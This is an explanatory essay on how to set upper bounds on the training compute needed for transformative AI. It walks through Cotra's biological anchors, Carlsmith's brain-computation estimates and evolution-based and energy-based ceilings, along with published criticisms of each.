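# Upper bounds on the compute needed for transformative AI

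## What is being estimated, and what an upper bound on it means

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One common way to judge how near it is starts by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. Researchers' estimates run from about 1e24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to beyond 1e41. The top of that range is a hundred million billion times the bottom, so the range is nearly useless as a prediction. Researchers may still be able to support a more modest claim, called an upper bound, that a particular amount of computation would probably be enough.

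Most of the figures in this discussion come from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to estimate when training a transformative system would become affordable. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, and the answer affected what it should fund. She uses six "biological anchors", most of them quantities taken from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and turns each into a probability distribution over the computation that training would take. The middle values of the six run from about 1e28 to about 1e41. She circulated the work as a draft and, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, called its numbers "very much in flux". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later published a summary in which some middle values differ from hers by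 up to about a factor of ten, and some of the anchors' weights by up to about five percentage points, but these differences are small compared with the total spread.

### Training, FLOP and the target

A programmer can give a computer explicit instructions for a task, or can train it. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay account of Cotra's method by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, describes training as a brute-force alternative to programming. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The network takes in an example, such as a photograph, and classifies it as a dog or a cat. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the network more accurate on similar examples. After a million photographs the network is good at the task, and nobody has had to write down what a cat looks like. Training takes a great deal of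 arithmetic, and the amount grows with the size of the network and with the length and number of its attempts.

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s needs a billion seconds, about 32 years, to perform 1e24 FLOP. Because the totals differ so much, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP and was the largest run of 2019 by Cotra's reckoning. Training PaLM, a Google language model that Epoch AI cites in its summary of 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP.

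The estimate also needs a definition of TAI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), an interview about her draft, Cotra defines TAI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. Growth would rise from about 3 per cent a year to about 30, and the economy would double roughly every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. This definition refers only to effects, so it leaves open what the system looks like inside. The calculation needs something more definite, so Cotra uses a single trained model that would bring about such growth if people ran many copies of it everywhere.

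### Why the requirement needs a date

The compute requirement is the smallest number of training FLOP that would suffice for TAI, given the algorithms of a stated year.

The compute needed for TAI depends on the year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less arithmetic. Cotra's evidence for this came mainly from an experiment by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers to the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. The best 2019 design needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. An estimate such as "TAI needs 1e30 FLOP" therefore has a definite meaning only if we know which year's algorithms the training run would use. Cotra's figures all refer to 2020, with a few years allowed for researchers to experiment.

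Effective compute is training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, which makes runs from different years comparable. For example, a run that uses 1e26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms. Equivalently, if transformative AI required 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it would require only 1e29 with the newer ones. Comparing the raw FLOP of a recent run with a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms therefore overstates the remaining gap.

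The conversion is rougher than the example suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's work, cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. A figure like "ten times as efficient" therefore applies to a particular task, and nobody has measured it for producing TAI. A multiplier also does not capture a breakthrough that makes possible what no amount of computation could do before.

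Later researchers can always fall back on the methods of 2020, so an amount of compute that would have been enough with those methods stays enough. Better methods may reduce the amount needed and so make an upper bound looser than necessary, but they can't make it false.

### The best guess, the hard bound and the soft bound

When people quote a single figure for the compute requirement, they may mean the most likely value, a hard upper bound, or a soft upper bound. The requirement cannot exceed a hard upper bound if the stated premises hold. It exceeds a soft upper bound only with a stated small probability, such as one in ten.

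An invented forecaster makes the difference visible. She considers five possible values for the requirement and gives each a probability.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Probability of exactly this value | Probability that this much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 10% | 10% |
| 1e30 | 25% | 35% |
| 1e33 | 30% | 65% |
| 1e37 | 25% | 90% |
| 1e42 | 10% | 100% |

Her most likely value is 1e33, which is also her median, because the probability in the last column passes one half there. Her soft upper bound at 90 per cent is 1e37, ten thousand times higher. If she is certain that her list is complete, 1e42 is a hard bound.

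Suppose a critic persuades her that 1e33 was much too high and that its 30 per cent belongs at 1e30. The median drops by three OOMs, but the soft bound doesn't change, because the critic only moved probability that was already below it. To raise the soft bound, he would have to argue that more than 10 per cent of the probability belongs above 1e37, which would need different evidence.

Cotra's distribution is similar. If we reduce each of her six anchors to its median and add up the weights from the lowest anchor upwards, the total passes one half at about 3e34 FLOP and reaches 90 per cent only at the highest anchor, at about 1e41. The remaining 10 per cent is her probability that none of the anchors would work out in any form. She thinks a figure nearer 25 per cent is defensible but does not see how anyone would argue for 50. Quoting the total as "90 per cent at 1e41" would be slightly misleading,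 because the highest anchor is itself a distribution, with half of its 10 per cent weight above 1e41. Her probability that 1e41 FLOP would fall short is therefore about 15 per cent or a little more.

The word "hard" promises more than it delivers, since everything hangs on the premises. Write R for the requirement and B for the bound. If the premises guarantee that R is at most B, then

P(R > B) ≤ P(at least one premise is false).

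Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that all the premises are true has only a soft bound, at 90 per cent. In practice, every hard bound on TAI becomes a soft one once we account for uncertainty about its premises.

### How a wasteful method sets a cap

This is where "smallest" in the definition comes in. Think of a bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each. Whoever tries all 10,000 combinations will open it. As a description of how thieves work this is hopeless, since a thief would feel for the right click or cut the chain, but it does establish that nobody needs more than 10,000 tries. The same reasoning carries over to training. If C(m) is the cost of a method m that would produce TAI, then

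R = the minimum of C(m) over all methods that work,

and so R ≤ C(m) for any single working method, however clumsy. A second working method can lower the cap and can never raise it. An estimate can thus be poor as a prediction and sound as a bound.

Cotra uses this logic twice, first for what the system can do and then for how it is trained. Her target is a "virtual human", a model that does what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She calls this "sufficient if not quite necessary" for transformative growth, since a system that is less capable overall, or capable in a different pattern, might be enough. On training, she argues in a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that once one route to TAI is affordable, it is plausible that somebody gets there by "that route or any cheaper route". She does not claim that developers will train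 one enormous model by brute force. She treats the resulting dates more cautiously than this logic alone would suggest, as a rough central estimate, because other considerations point towards later dates.

An upper bound fails only if the method it is based on would not work. Objections that the method is absurdly expensive, or that no sensible engineer would use it, are reasons not to treat the estimate as a prediction, but they don't undermine the bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk and the "Eliezer" of Karnofsky's title, raised an objection that would undermine it. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's level if it were scaled up to the size of a brain. In that case, the compute needed to scale it up would not be an upper bound for TAI. Karnofsky answered that he was not counting on that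 exact design either, but thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given decades for further innovation. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the regular relation between computation and performance had mostly held. This is evidence against the early stall Yudkowsky described, though it doesn't prove that the relation continues all the way to TAI.

### What every such bound takes for granted

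Trying all 10,000 combinations will open a lock only if the dials turn, the person notices when it opens, and nobody interrupts (at five seconds a try, the job takes about fourteen hours). Upper bounds on training compute depend on similar conditions, which FLOP figures do not include.

Researchers need a search method that finds a good model when one exists. Current training adjusts parameters in small steps, each in whichever direction improves the result. Cotra allows that for every transformative model there might be astronomically many dead ends, which are settings that no small step improves, and that any method researchers try might get stuck in one. In that case, extra computation would not help much.

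Cotra gives her 90 per cent on the assumption that the data and training environments are available. A training environment is the simulated or real setting in which a model acts and gets feedback. Simulating one also takes computation, though probably a minor amount for today's kinds of training. The amount is much less obviously minor for a re-run of evolution, so the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* questions whether that anchor is an upper bound at all.

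Training a transformative model also takes people and time. Karnofsky points out that a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a set-up in which the model gets an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. He thinks this last step could turn out to be prohibitively difficult. Filan noted to Cotra that a machine performing 1e20 FLOP/s would need some 1e5 days, or roughly 300 years, to perform 1e30 FLOP. Using many more machines would shorten the run, but only if the training does not have to happen in sequence. Cotra replied that it often doesn't. Given 100 million examples, the most effective approach is often to process them 100,000 at a time, in only 1,000 successive steps. She was less sure that this would work for the anchors that require the most compute, where a single lesson may take months or years of experience to learn.

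Finally, the virtual human transforms the economy only if people can afford to run very many copies of it, and the compute requirement covers training but not running those copies.

### A bound in FLOP is not a bound in years

Much of the argument over Cotra's report has been about her dates. Converting FLOP to years requires estimates of the price of computation, the willingness to spend money on it, and the pace of algorithmic progress, which together determine how fast the effective compute of the largest runs grows. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a comparison by John Crox, puts the growth implied by Cotra's forecast at about 3.6 times a year and the observed growth at about 10.7 times. If the largest run used 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and the requirement is 1e35, effective compute must grow by twelve orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years at the slower rate and just under 12 at the faster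 one. The requirement is the same in both cases, so a forecast date can be wrong by a decade even if the FLOP estimate is right.

Estimated dates can also be too early. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, because data, testing and regulation would lag behind affordable computation. She expected it to understate the chance towards 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path. An upper bound on the date therefore needs an upper bound on the compute required, a lower bound on how fast effective compute grows, and some reason to think that the data, environments and experiments will be ready when the computation is.

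## Estimates from the human brain and a human lifetime

The human brain can already do what Cotra requires of her virtual human, so it is a natural starting point for an estimate. Five of her six anchors use an estimate of how much computation the brain performs each second. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, produced such an estimate for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

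Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. The amount he estimates is therefore sufficient, but may be well above the minimum. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives a probability of under 10 per cent that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These figures are for running a finished system, not for training one.

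### Counting synapses

Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse pushes the voltage of the next cell slightly up or down. Carlsmith's main method is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses and assign each a number of FLOP.

The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. For the average firing rate he uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, far below the 100 that some older estimates assumed. His main reason is energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The count is then

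(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 1e13 to 1e15 events per second.

Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per synaptic event, because the model only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. His high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else the simple model omits. The resulting range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

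The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. This takes between 100 FLOP/s per neuron with a very simple rule and 1e6 with equations for the electrical currents in the cell. For 1e11 neurons, the total is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and he guesses that 1 to 100 FLOP per event would be enough to model this. He adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, mostly because they are slower, less precisely targeted or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks.

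The close agreement between these ranges is only weak evidence that they are right, because Carlsmith, by his own account, did not work them out independently. He started from one FLOP per event and then noted that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the various complications.

The range could be too low. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The branches that receive a neuron's signals may also do substantial computing. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that the network needs about 1e10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed as much, the brain would need 1e21 FLOP/s, which is his 10 per cent limit. He suspects that such networks are larger than necessary, but nobody has shown how much smaller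 they could be.

Neuroscientists can't settle the matter by testing a simpler animal either. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, researchers still had not built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

The range could also be too high. Consider the same method applied to a V100, a graphics chip with about 2e10 transistors that each switch about 1e9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per switch gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 1e14. Someone who doesn't know how a machine works can easily overestimate its compute by counting parts that are far too small. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger overall, but he warns that the experts who talked to him may have favored lower numbers from the start.

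For an upper bound, only missing complexity is a problem, since a wasteful estimate is still sufficient.

### Comparing the brain with machines that see

Carlsmith's second method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the machine's compute to the whole brain. In the best-known example, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina. He assumed that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and that the retina does this ten times a second for each of the million fibres that leave the eye. That makes 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is up to about 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

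More recent models lead to much higher estimates. Carlsmith looked at two artificial networks that predict the firing of retinal cells in response to natural images, and estimated that they use about 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per output cell. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives estimates of 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on the network and on whether one scales by weight, neurons or synapses. These are higher than Moravec's estimate partly because he counted the compute needed to detect edges and motion, while the networks reproduce the cells' spikes.

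Another estimate compares an image classifier with the visual cortex, where the brain does much of its later image processing. EfficientNet-B2, which has roughly human accuracy on a standard test, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex holds 1 per cent of the brain's neurons and devotes 1 per cent of its capacity to naming objects, the whole brain would need 1e10 × 100 × 100 = 1e14 FLOP/s. The first percentage is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 10, and nobody knows the second. The classifier also does only a small part of what vision involves. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low, which seems about right.

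### The limit set by energy

Only one of Carlsmith's methods is designed to produce an upper bound. It uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics according to which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3e-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / 3e-21, or about 7e21, bits per second. Sandberg (2016), whom Carlsmith cites, used a somewhat smaller energy per bit and arrived at about 2e22.

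This argument doesn't depend on a count of synapses or a theory of how they work. It does require a further step, because the principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, while the estimate concerns how many FLOP a digital computer would need to do the same job. These numbers can differ. For example, an analogue circuit can add two currents by joining them in one wire, whereas a digital chip needs many small logical steps to compute the same sum. If the brain does much of its computation through physical processes like this, a digital replacement might need many FLOP for every bit the brain erases.

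The physics is solid, but Carlsmith says that the method does not give an airtight bound on FLOP/s. He still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. Several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were quite confident in arguments of this kind, and his other methods mostly give lower estimates.

### From a brain to a lifetime

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra supposes that a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's central figure, the total is

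1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

This is only about ten times what AlphaStar used. The uncertainty about the brain carries over in full, since the second factor hardly varies.

| Brain computation (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Lifetime total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Low end of the synapse count | 1e22 |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 1e24 |
| 1e17 | High end of the synapse count | 1e26 |
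| 1e21 | Carlsmith gives under 10% to needing more | 1e30 |
| 7e21 | Landauer's principle at 20 watts, one FLOP per erased bit | 7e30 |

Cotra does not use 1e24 as her estimate. She moves the median up by about three OOMs, to 1e27, and gives four reasons.

Machine learning systems already need far more experience than people do, even systems that were not close to transformative. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 100 lifetimes of reading by one estimate. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar had 10,000.

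Her next reason is the size of the model. In her other calculations, she assumes that a transformative model needs about ten times the brain's computation per second, because human designs are probably less efficient than evolved ones. A model that does ten times as much computation per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, so it also needs more data. Making the model one OOM larger therefore increases training compute by about two OOMs.

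She also draws on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. Running a human technology typically takes 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as running its natural counterpart, while making one takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. A lifetime of learning seems to her more like making a brain than running one.

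Finally, babies may inherit some knowledge, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like, how languages are structured, or where one object ends and another begins. Researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build this knowledge into a model, or use extra compute to let the model learn it.

The first two reasons overlap, since both are about models needing more data than people. The ratios for the three game and language systems range from 100 to 10,000, so a factor of 1,000 falls in the middle. But the argument gives no reason to choose three OOMs over two or five, and Cotra says she settled on it "somewhat arbitrarily". A later section discusses how much such a choice depends on its starting point.

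She then adjusts for the fact that nobody had built TAI by 2020. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. If a run of that size, or one a few hundred times larger, could have produced TAI, some company would probably have paid for it. She therefore rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and discounts those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removes about 30 per cent of the anchor's probability and moves its median to 1e28 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, she gives the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent in her final mixture.

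Cotra has another reason for giving the lifetime anchor a low weight. Suppose a transformative model has 1e15 parameters and uses 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, as her other anchors suggest. With one training example per parameter, training takes 1e31 FLOP even if each example lasts only one second. The lifetime anchor could be right only if the model were far smaller and learned from very short examples, or if a large model learned from far less data than current trends predict. She considers both unlikely.

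### Whether a lifetime's computation is a cap

A newborn brain and 32 years of experience produce a skilled adult. If the central estimate of the brain's computing power is right, some combination of starting design and learning rule can reach human ability with about 1e24 FLOP. A virtual human would be enough for TAI, so 1e24 FLOP looks like an upper bound of the bicycle-lock kind.

The trouble is that nobody knows how to carry out the method. The 32 years begin with a brain that evolution has already designed, including its layout, its learning rules and its inherited knowledge. Let L be the computation of a lifetime's learning, and D the computation needed to find a starting design as good as a newborn's. Then

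R ≤ D + L,

and the lifetime anchor estimates only L.

Researchers could make D very small by understanding how people learn, because the compute requirement counts only the FLOP spent on training, not the thinking that goes into an algorithm. But the requirement also depends on which year's algorithms are used. If somebody discovers an equivalent of the newborn's design, about 1e24 FLOP will be enough from that year on. That figure is not an upper bound for 2020, because nobody had such an algorithm then. Cotra's evidence about the training needs of existing models suggests that 2020 algorithms were far from matching the newborn's design, and training runs since then have used more than 1e24 FLOP without producing TAI.

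Adding three OOMs to the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP doesn't make it an upper bound. Cotra chose the resulting 1e27 FLOP as a median, so even someone who fully accepts the anchor should expect that figure to be too low about half the time. Her distribution is also very wide, with a standard deviation of about five OOMs and a longer tail on the high side. A symmetrical distribution of that width would reach 90 per cent only above 1e33 FLOP, and the longer tail raises that threshold further. A soft upper bound based on the lifetime anchor would therefore have to be in that region, far above the 1e24 FLOP that made the anchor attractive.

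### The genome as a parameter count

The genome anchor is meant to account for the inherited design. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes about 7.5e8 bytes. Cotra uses this as the number of parameters that training has to find. The reasoning is that evolution searched through short genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

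The amount of training data depends on the number of parameters. A conventional network that runs on as much computation as Cotra expects would have about 3e14 parameters, roughly 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome.

Each training example, on the other hand, is very long. Evolution judges a genome by whether its owner survives and has children, and that takes years to find out. The effective horizon length, meaning how much experience a model needs to get one informative training signal, is therefore between 1 and 32 years in this anchor, with an average of about 5 years, or 1.7e8 seconds. With one example per parameter, the calculation is

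1e16 FLOP per second of experience × 1.7e8 seconds × 7.5e8 examples ≈ 1.3e33 FLOP.

Cotra takes the number of examples from a statistical relation between model size and data, and her median comes out at about 3e33.

She doubts that researchers could build such a system soon. Today's networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step. A model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes would have to perform millions, so most of its structure would come from a fixed plan that turns a small file into a huge working network. Embryonic development does this in the body, and researchers would have to understand it well enough to imitate it, or invent something as good. She argues that if this were easy, they would already be doing it, because it would save a great deal of computation. Even with such a plan, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps might not work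 well on so compressed a description.

Cotra prefers a looser reading of the anchor, in which researchers might train an ordinary large network mostly on short examples that need little compute, and use the genome only to estimate how many long, compute-heavy examples it would need. She tested this idea on a smaller case. A mouse has about as much DNA as a human, and she supposes that a model with at least a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain could learn a new video game as well as a person does. If each example is an hour of play, the training would need 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8, or about 2.7e23 FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. Training an ordinary network on the same problem would cost about $200 million. By 2020 several groups had tried to train models that pick up complex new skills within minutes, and none had succeeded, although $2 million was well within their budgets.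 Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. The test has the same weakness as her correction to the lifetime anchor, because failure by 2020 may only show that nobody had yet found the right set-up.

As an upper bound, 3e33 FLOP is safer than 1e24 FLOP because it includes a long search for what the brain inherits. But it estimates the compute for a search that nobody knows how to run. Evolution had the machinery that turns genomes into brains, and it did not use the training methods of machine learning to improve genomes. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that researchers could find a workable substitute for both that machinery and evolution's way of improving genomes should put no more than about one-in-three confidence in this estimate as an upper bound.

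The small size of the genome can also be misleading. The combination of the bicycle lock is only four digits long, but a person who doesn't know it may need 10,000 tries. Likewise, the finished design takes up only 7.5e8 bytes, but finding it could have taken almost any amount of computation. To estimate D without assuming a shortcut, we have to estimate how much computation evolution's search took.

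## Estimates from evolution

Evolution found a design as good as the newborn brain, so the computation it used could serve as an estimate of D. For the highest of her six anchors, Cotra adds up all the computation animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared, and gets about 1e41 FLOP. Researchers who followed this route would not need to understand how brains learn or how a genome builds one, as long as they searched as well as natural selection did, with as much computation.

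*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects criticisms of the figure and tries to estimate how much each would change it. It calls the anchor a "soft upper bound". Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months and posted it as a draft that might contain errors, so some of their numbers should be treated with caution.

### How the total comes to 1e41

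Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first neurons to when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, about 6e8 years ago. That is 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

For the amount of computation per second she uses nematodes, a group of tiny roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any moment. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 1e4 FLOP/s. The total is then

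1e16 seconds × 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s per worm = 1e41 FLOP.

Tiny animals such as nematodes probably contribute nearly all of the total computation over evolutionary history, even though one human brain does as much as 1e11 nematodes. Today's 7 billion people together perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, almost as much as all nematodes, but the human population became this large only very recently. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put it at under 10 million before farming. Ten million brains perform 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Tiny animals, by contrast, have probably been about as numerous as they are now for the whole period.

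The count uses today's nematodes, which are not our ancestors, as a proxy for the small animals that were. The species in our own lineage probably never had populations close to that of a whole phylum, so in this respect the count is too high.

The most uncertain input is the 1e4 FLOP/s per worm. Estimates of the time differ by a factor of about two, and estimates of the population by a factor of 100. The computation per worm could be off by much more, because it depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Cotra allows about 30 FLOP/s for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model of a neuron and 1.2 million for one with realistic electrical behaviour. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, a worm needs about 4e8 FLOP/s, and the total rises to 4e45 FLOP. Nobody could check Cotra's figure, even for this animal, without a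 simulation that behaves like the real worm.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate eight years earlier, using insects. They assume 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each, the count for a fruit fly. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. (The inputs they list seem to put the low end nearer 1e34.) A year has about 3e7 seconds, so the high end is a total of 3e51 FLOP, more than ten OOMs above Cotra's figure. Most of that gap comes from their most detailed neuron models, which need around 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron.

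### The environment that the brains lived in

Anyone who re-ran evolution would have to simulate more than brains. If b is the computation per second for all the brains, e the computation for bodies and surroundings, T the length of the history and n the number of attempts before one succeeds, the cost is

C = n × T × (b + e).

Cotra's figure is T × b. It leaves out e and sets n to 1.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that the estimate leaves out e, the compute needed to simulate the environment. A program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Similarly, simulating how a worm's neurons fire requires simulating what the worm touches and smells. He gave two examples of how much compute a simulated world might need. The video game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere has run on a machine capable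 of about 4e13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply these rates by a billion years and get between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41 FLOP.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that all 1e21 worms share a single game of Minecraft. If each worm needed its own environment of that quality, simulating the environments would take 5e11 × 1e21 × 1e16, or 5e48 FLOP. But a world shared by all the animals could be quite detailed without changing the answer much. If it got as much computation as the brains, 1e25 FLOP/s, the total would only double, and each of the Earth's roughly 5e14 square metres of surface would get 2e10 FLOP/s.

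Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve, made little progress and gave up. They considered simulating only as much detail as human senses can pick up, but that would leave out microorganisms, which affected human evolution without being visible. A smaller planet would need less computation but would also have fewer habitats and fewer mutations. Skipping long periods in which little changed would also save computation, but they didn't know which periods those were.

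Jennifer Lin, in her review of Cotra's report, adds that a simulation needs bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to their world. She thinks all this could take a significant fraction of the total computation, but gives no number. The fraction would have to be very large to change the anchor much. If the environment took 90 per cent of the computation, the anchor would rise by one OOM, and raising it by six would take 99.9999 per cent.

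Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. An artificial environment could test reasoning directly, possibly with far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain over its lifetime. This seems plausible, since AI programs already develop in simple games and symbolic mathematics.

But a sceptic can answer that nobody has evolved general intelligence in a toy world, and that natural evolution took place in a physically realistic world that didn't have to be simulated. Putting the simulated animals into robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but the robots would have to operate in real time, and important evolutionary steps might then take millions of years.

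### Simulating everything, and searching everywhere

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, makes a more basic objection. During a lifetime, neurons deserve special treatment, because their activity is what changes the brain as it learns. In evolution the thing that changes is DNA. An animal's thoughts affect its descendants' DNA only by helping it survive and breed, and its heart and gut do that too. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* therefore counts atoms: 1e28 in a person, times 1e10 people, times 1e6 for other life and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, this comes to 1e60 FLOP. (The post prints 1e70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo.)

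The point about DNA is right, so 1e41 does not measure all the computation evolution did. That doesn't mean a re-run of evolution has to simulate every atom. The 1e60 figure is also not a safe maximum for an atom-level simulation, because each atom's motion depends on its neighbours and one FLOP per second per atom is almost certainly far too little. The factor of 1e6 has no stated basis either.

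Lin's other objection is that evolution searched a much larger range of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to specify that range. Evolution tried brains with signals running forwards and backwards, complicated rules for how a cell's state changes, and wiring that alters during life. If the smaller range contains no design that works, searching it with more compute won't find one.

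She suggests that one could get an upper bound by defining a large enough range of designs and trying every one. This bound would be valid but too large to be useful. For example, there are 4 to the power of 3 billion possible genomes of human length, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Evolution relied on small changes being useful along the way rather than on trying every genome, so a re-run would need a range of designs where small changes are also useful.

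### A ceiling from sunlight

Ege Erdil, who has worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, bounds evolution's computation by the energy available for it, without counting animals. Living things need energy to compute, and nearly all of it comes from the sun. In his calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, the Earth has about 4e24 joules available a year. He converts this into computation using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, that energy could erase at most about 1e47 bits a year.

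He then makes four reductions:

| Reason | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 OOMs |
| One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 OOMs |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum | 4–5 OOMs |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2–3 OOMs |

These add up to between 10 and 13 OOMs. Erdil settles on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

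Only the first reduction is settled physics, and it alone gives a limit of 1e54 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a digital chip needs about 10 erasures for each FLOP on small numbers, which would make the limit 1e53 FLOP. The remaining eight orders of magnitude, from 1e53 down to 1e45, are judgement, so 1e45 FLOP is a soft bound even though the estimate starts from a physical law.

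Ahuja and Schmidt use the energy efficiency of humans instead of Landauer's limit. They argue that a joule used by a human yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight, since about 23 per cent of sunlight is reflected and another 29 per cent only warms the atmosphere. Their upper estimate is 2e40 FLOP based on the energy a whole body takes in as food, and 6e40 FLOP based on the energy of the brain alone. Their best guesses are about 2e37 and 9e37 FLOP, respectively.

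The derivation of the 2e40 estimate doesn't justify treating it as a tighter version of Cotra's bound. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would yield 2e47 FLOP, more than six OOMs above their figure for the brain. The efficiency of brains can't explain the difference, so it must come from other discounts in the calculation, which need their own justification.

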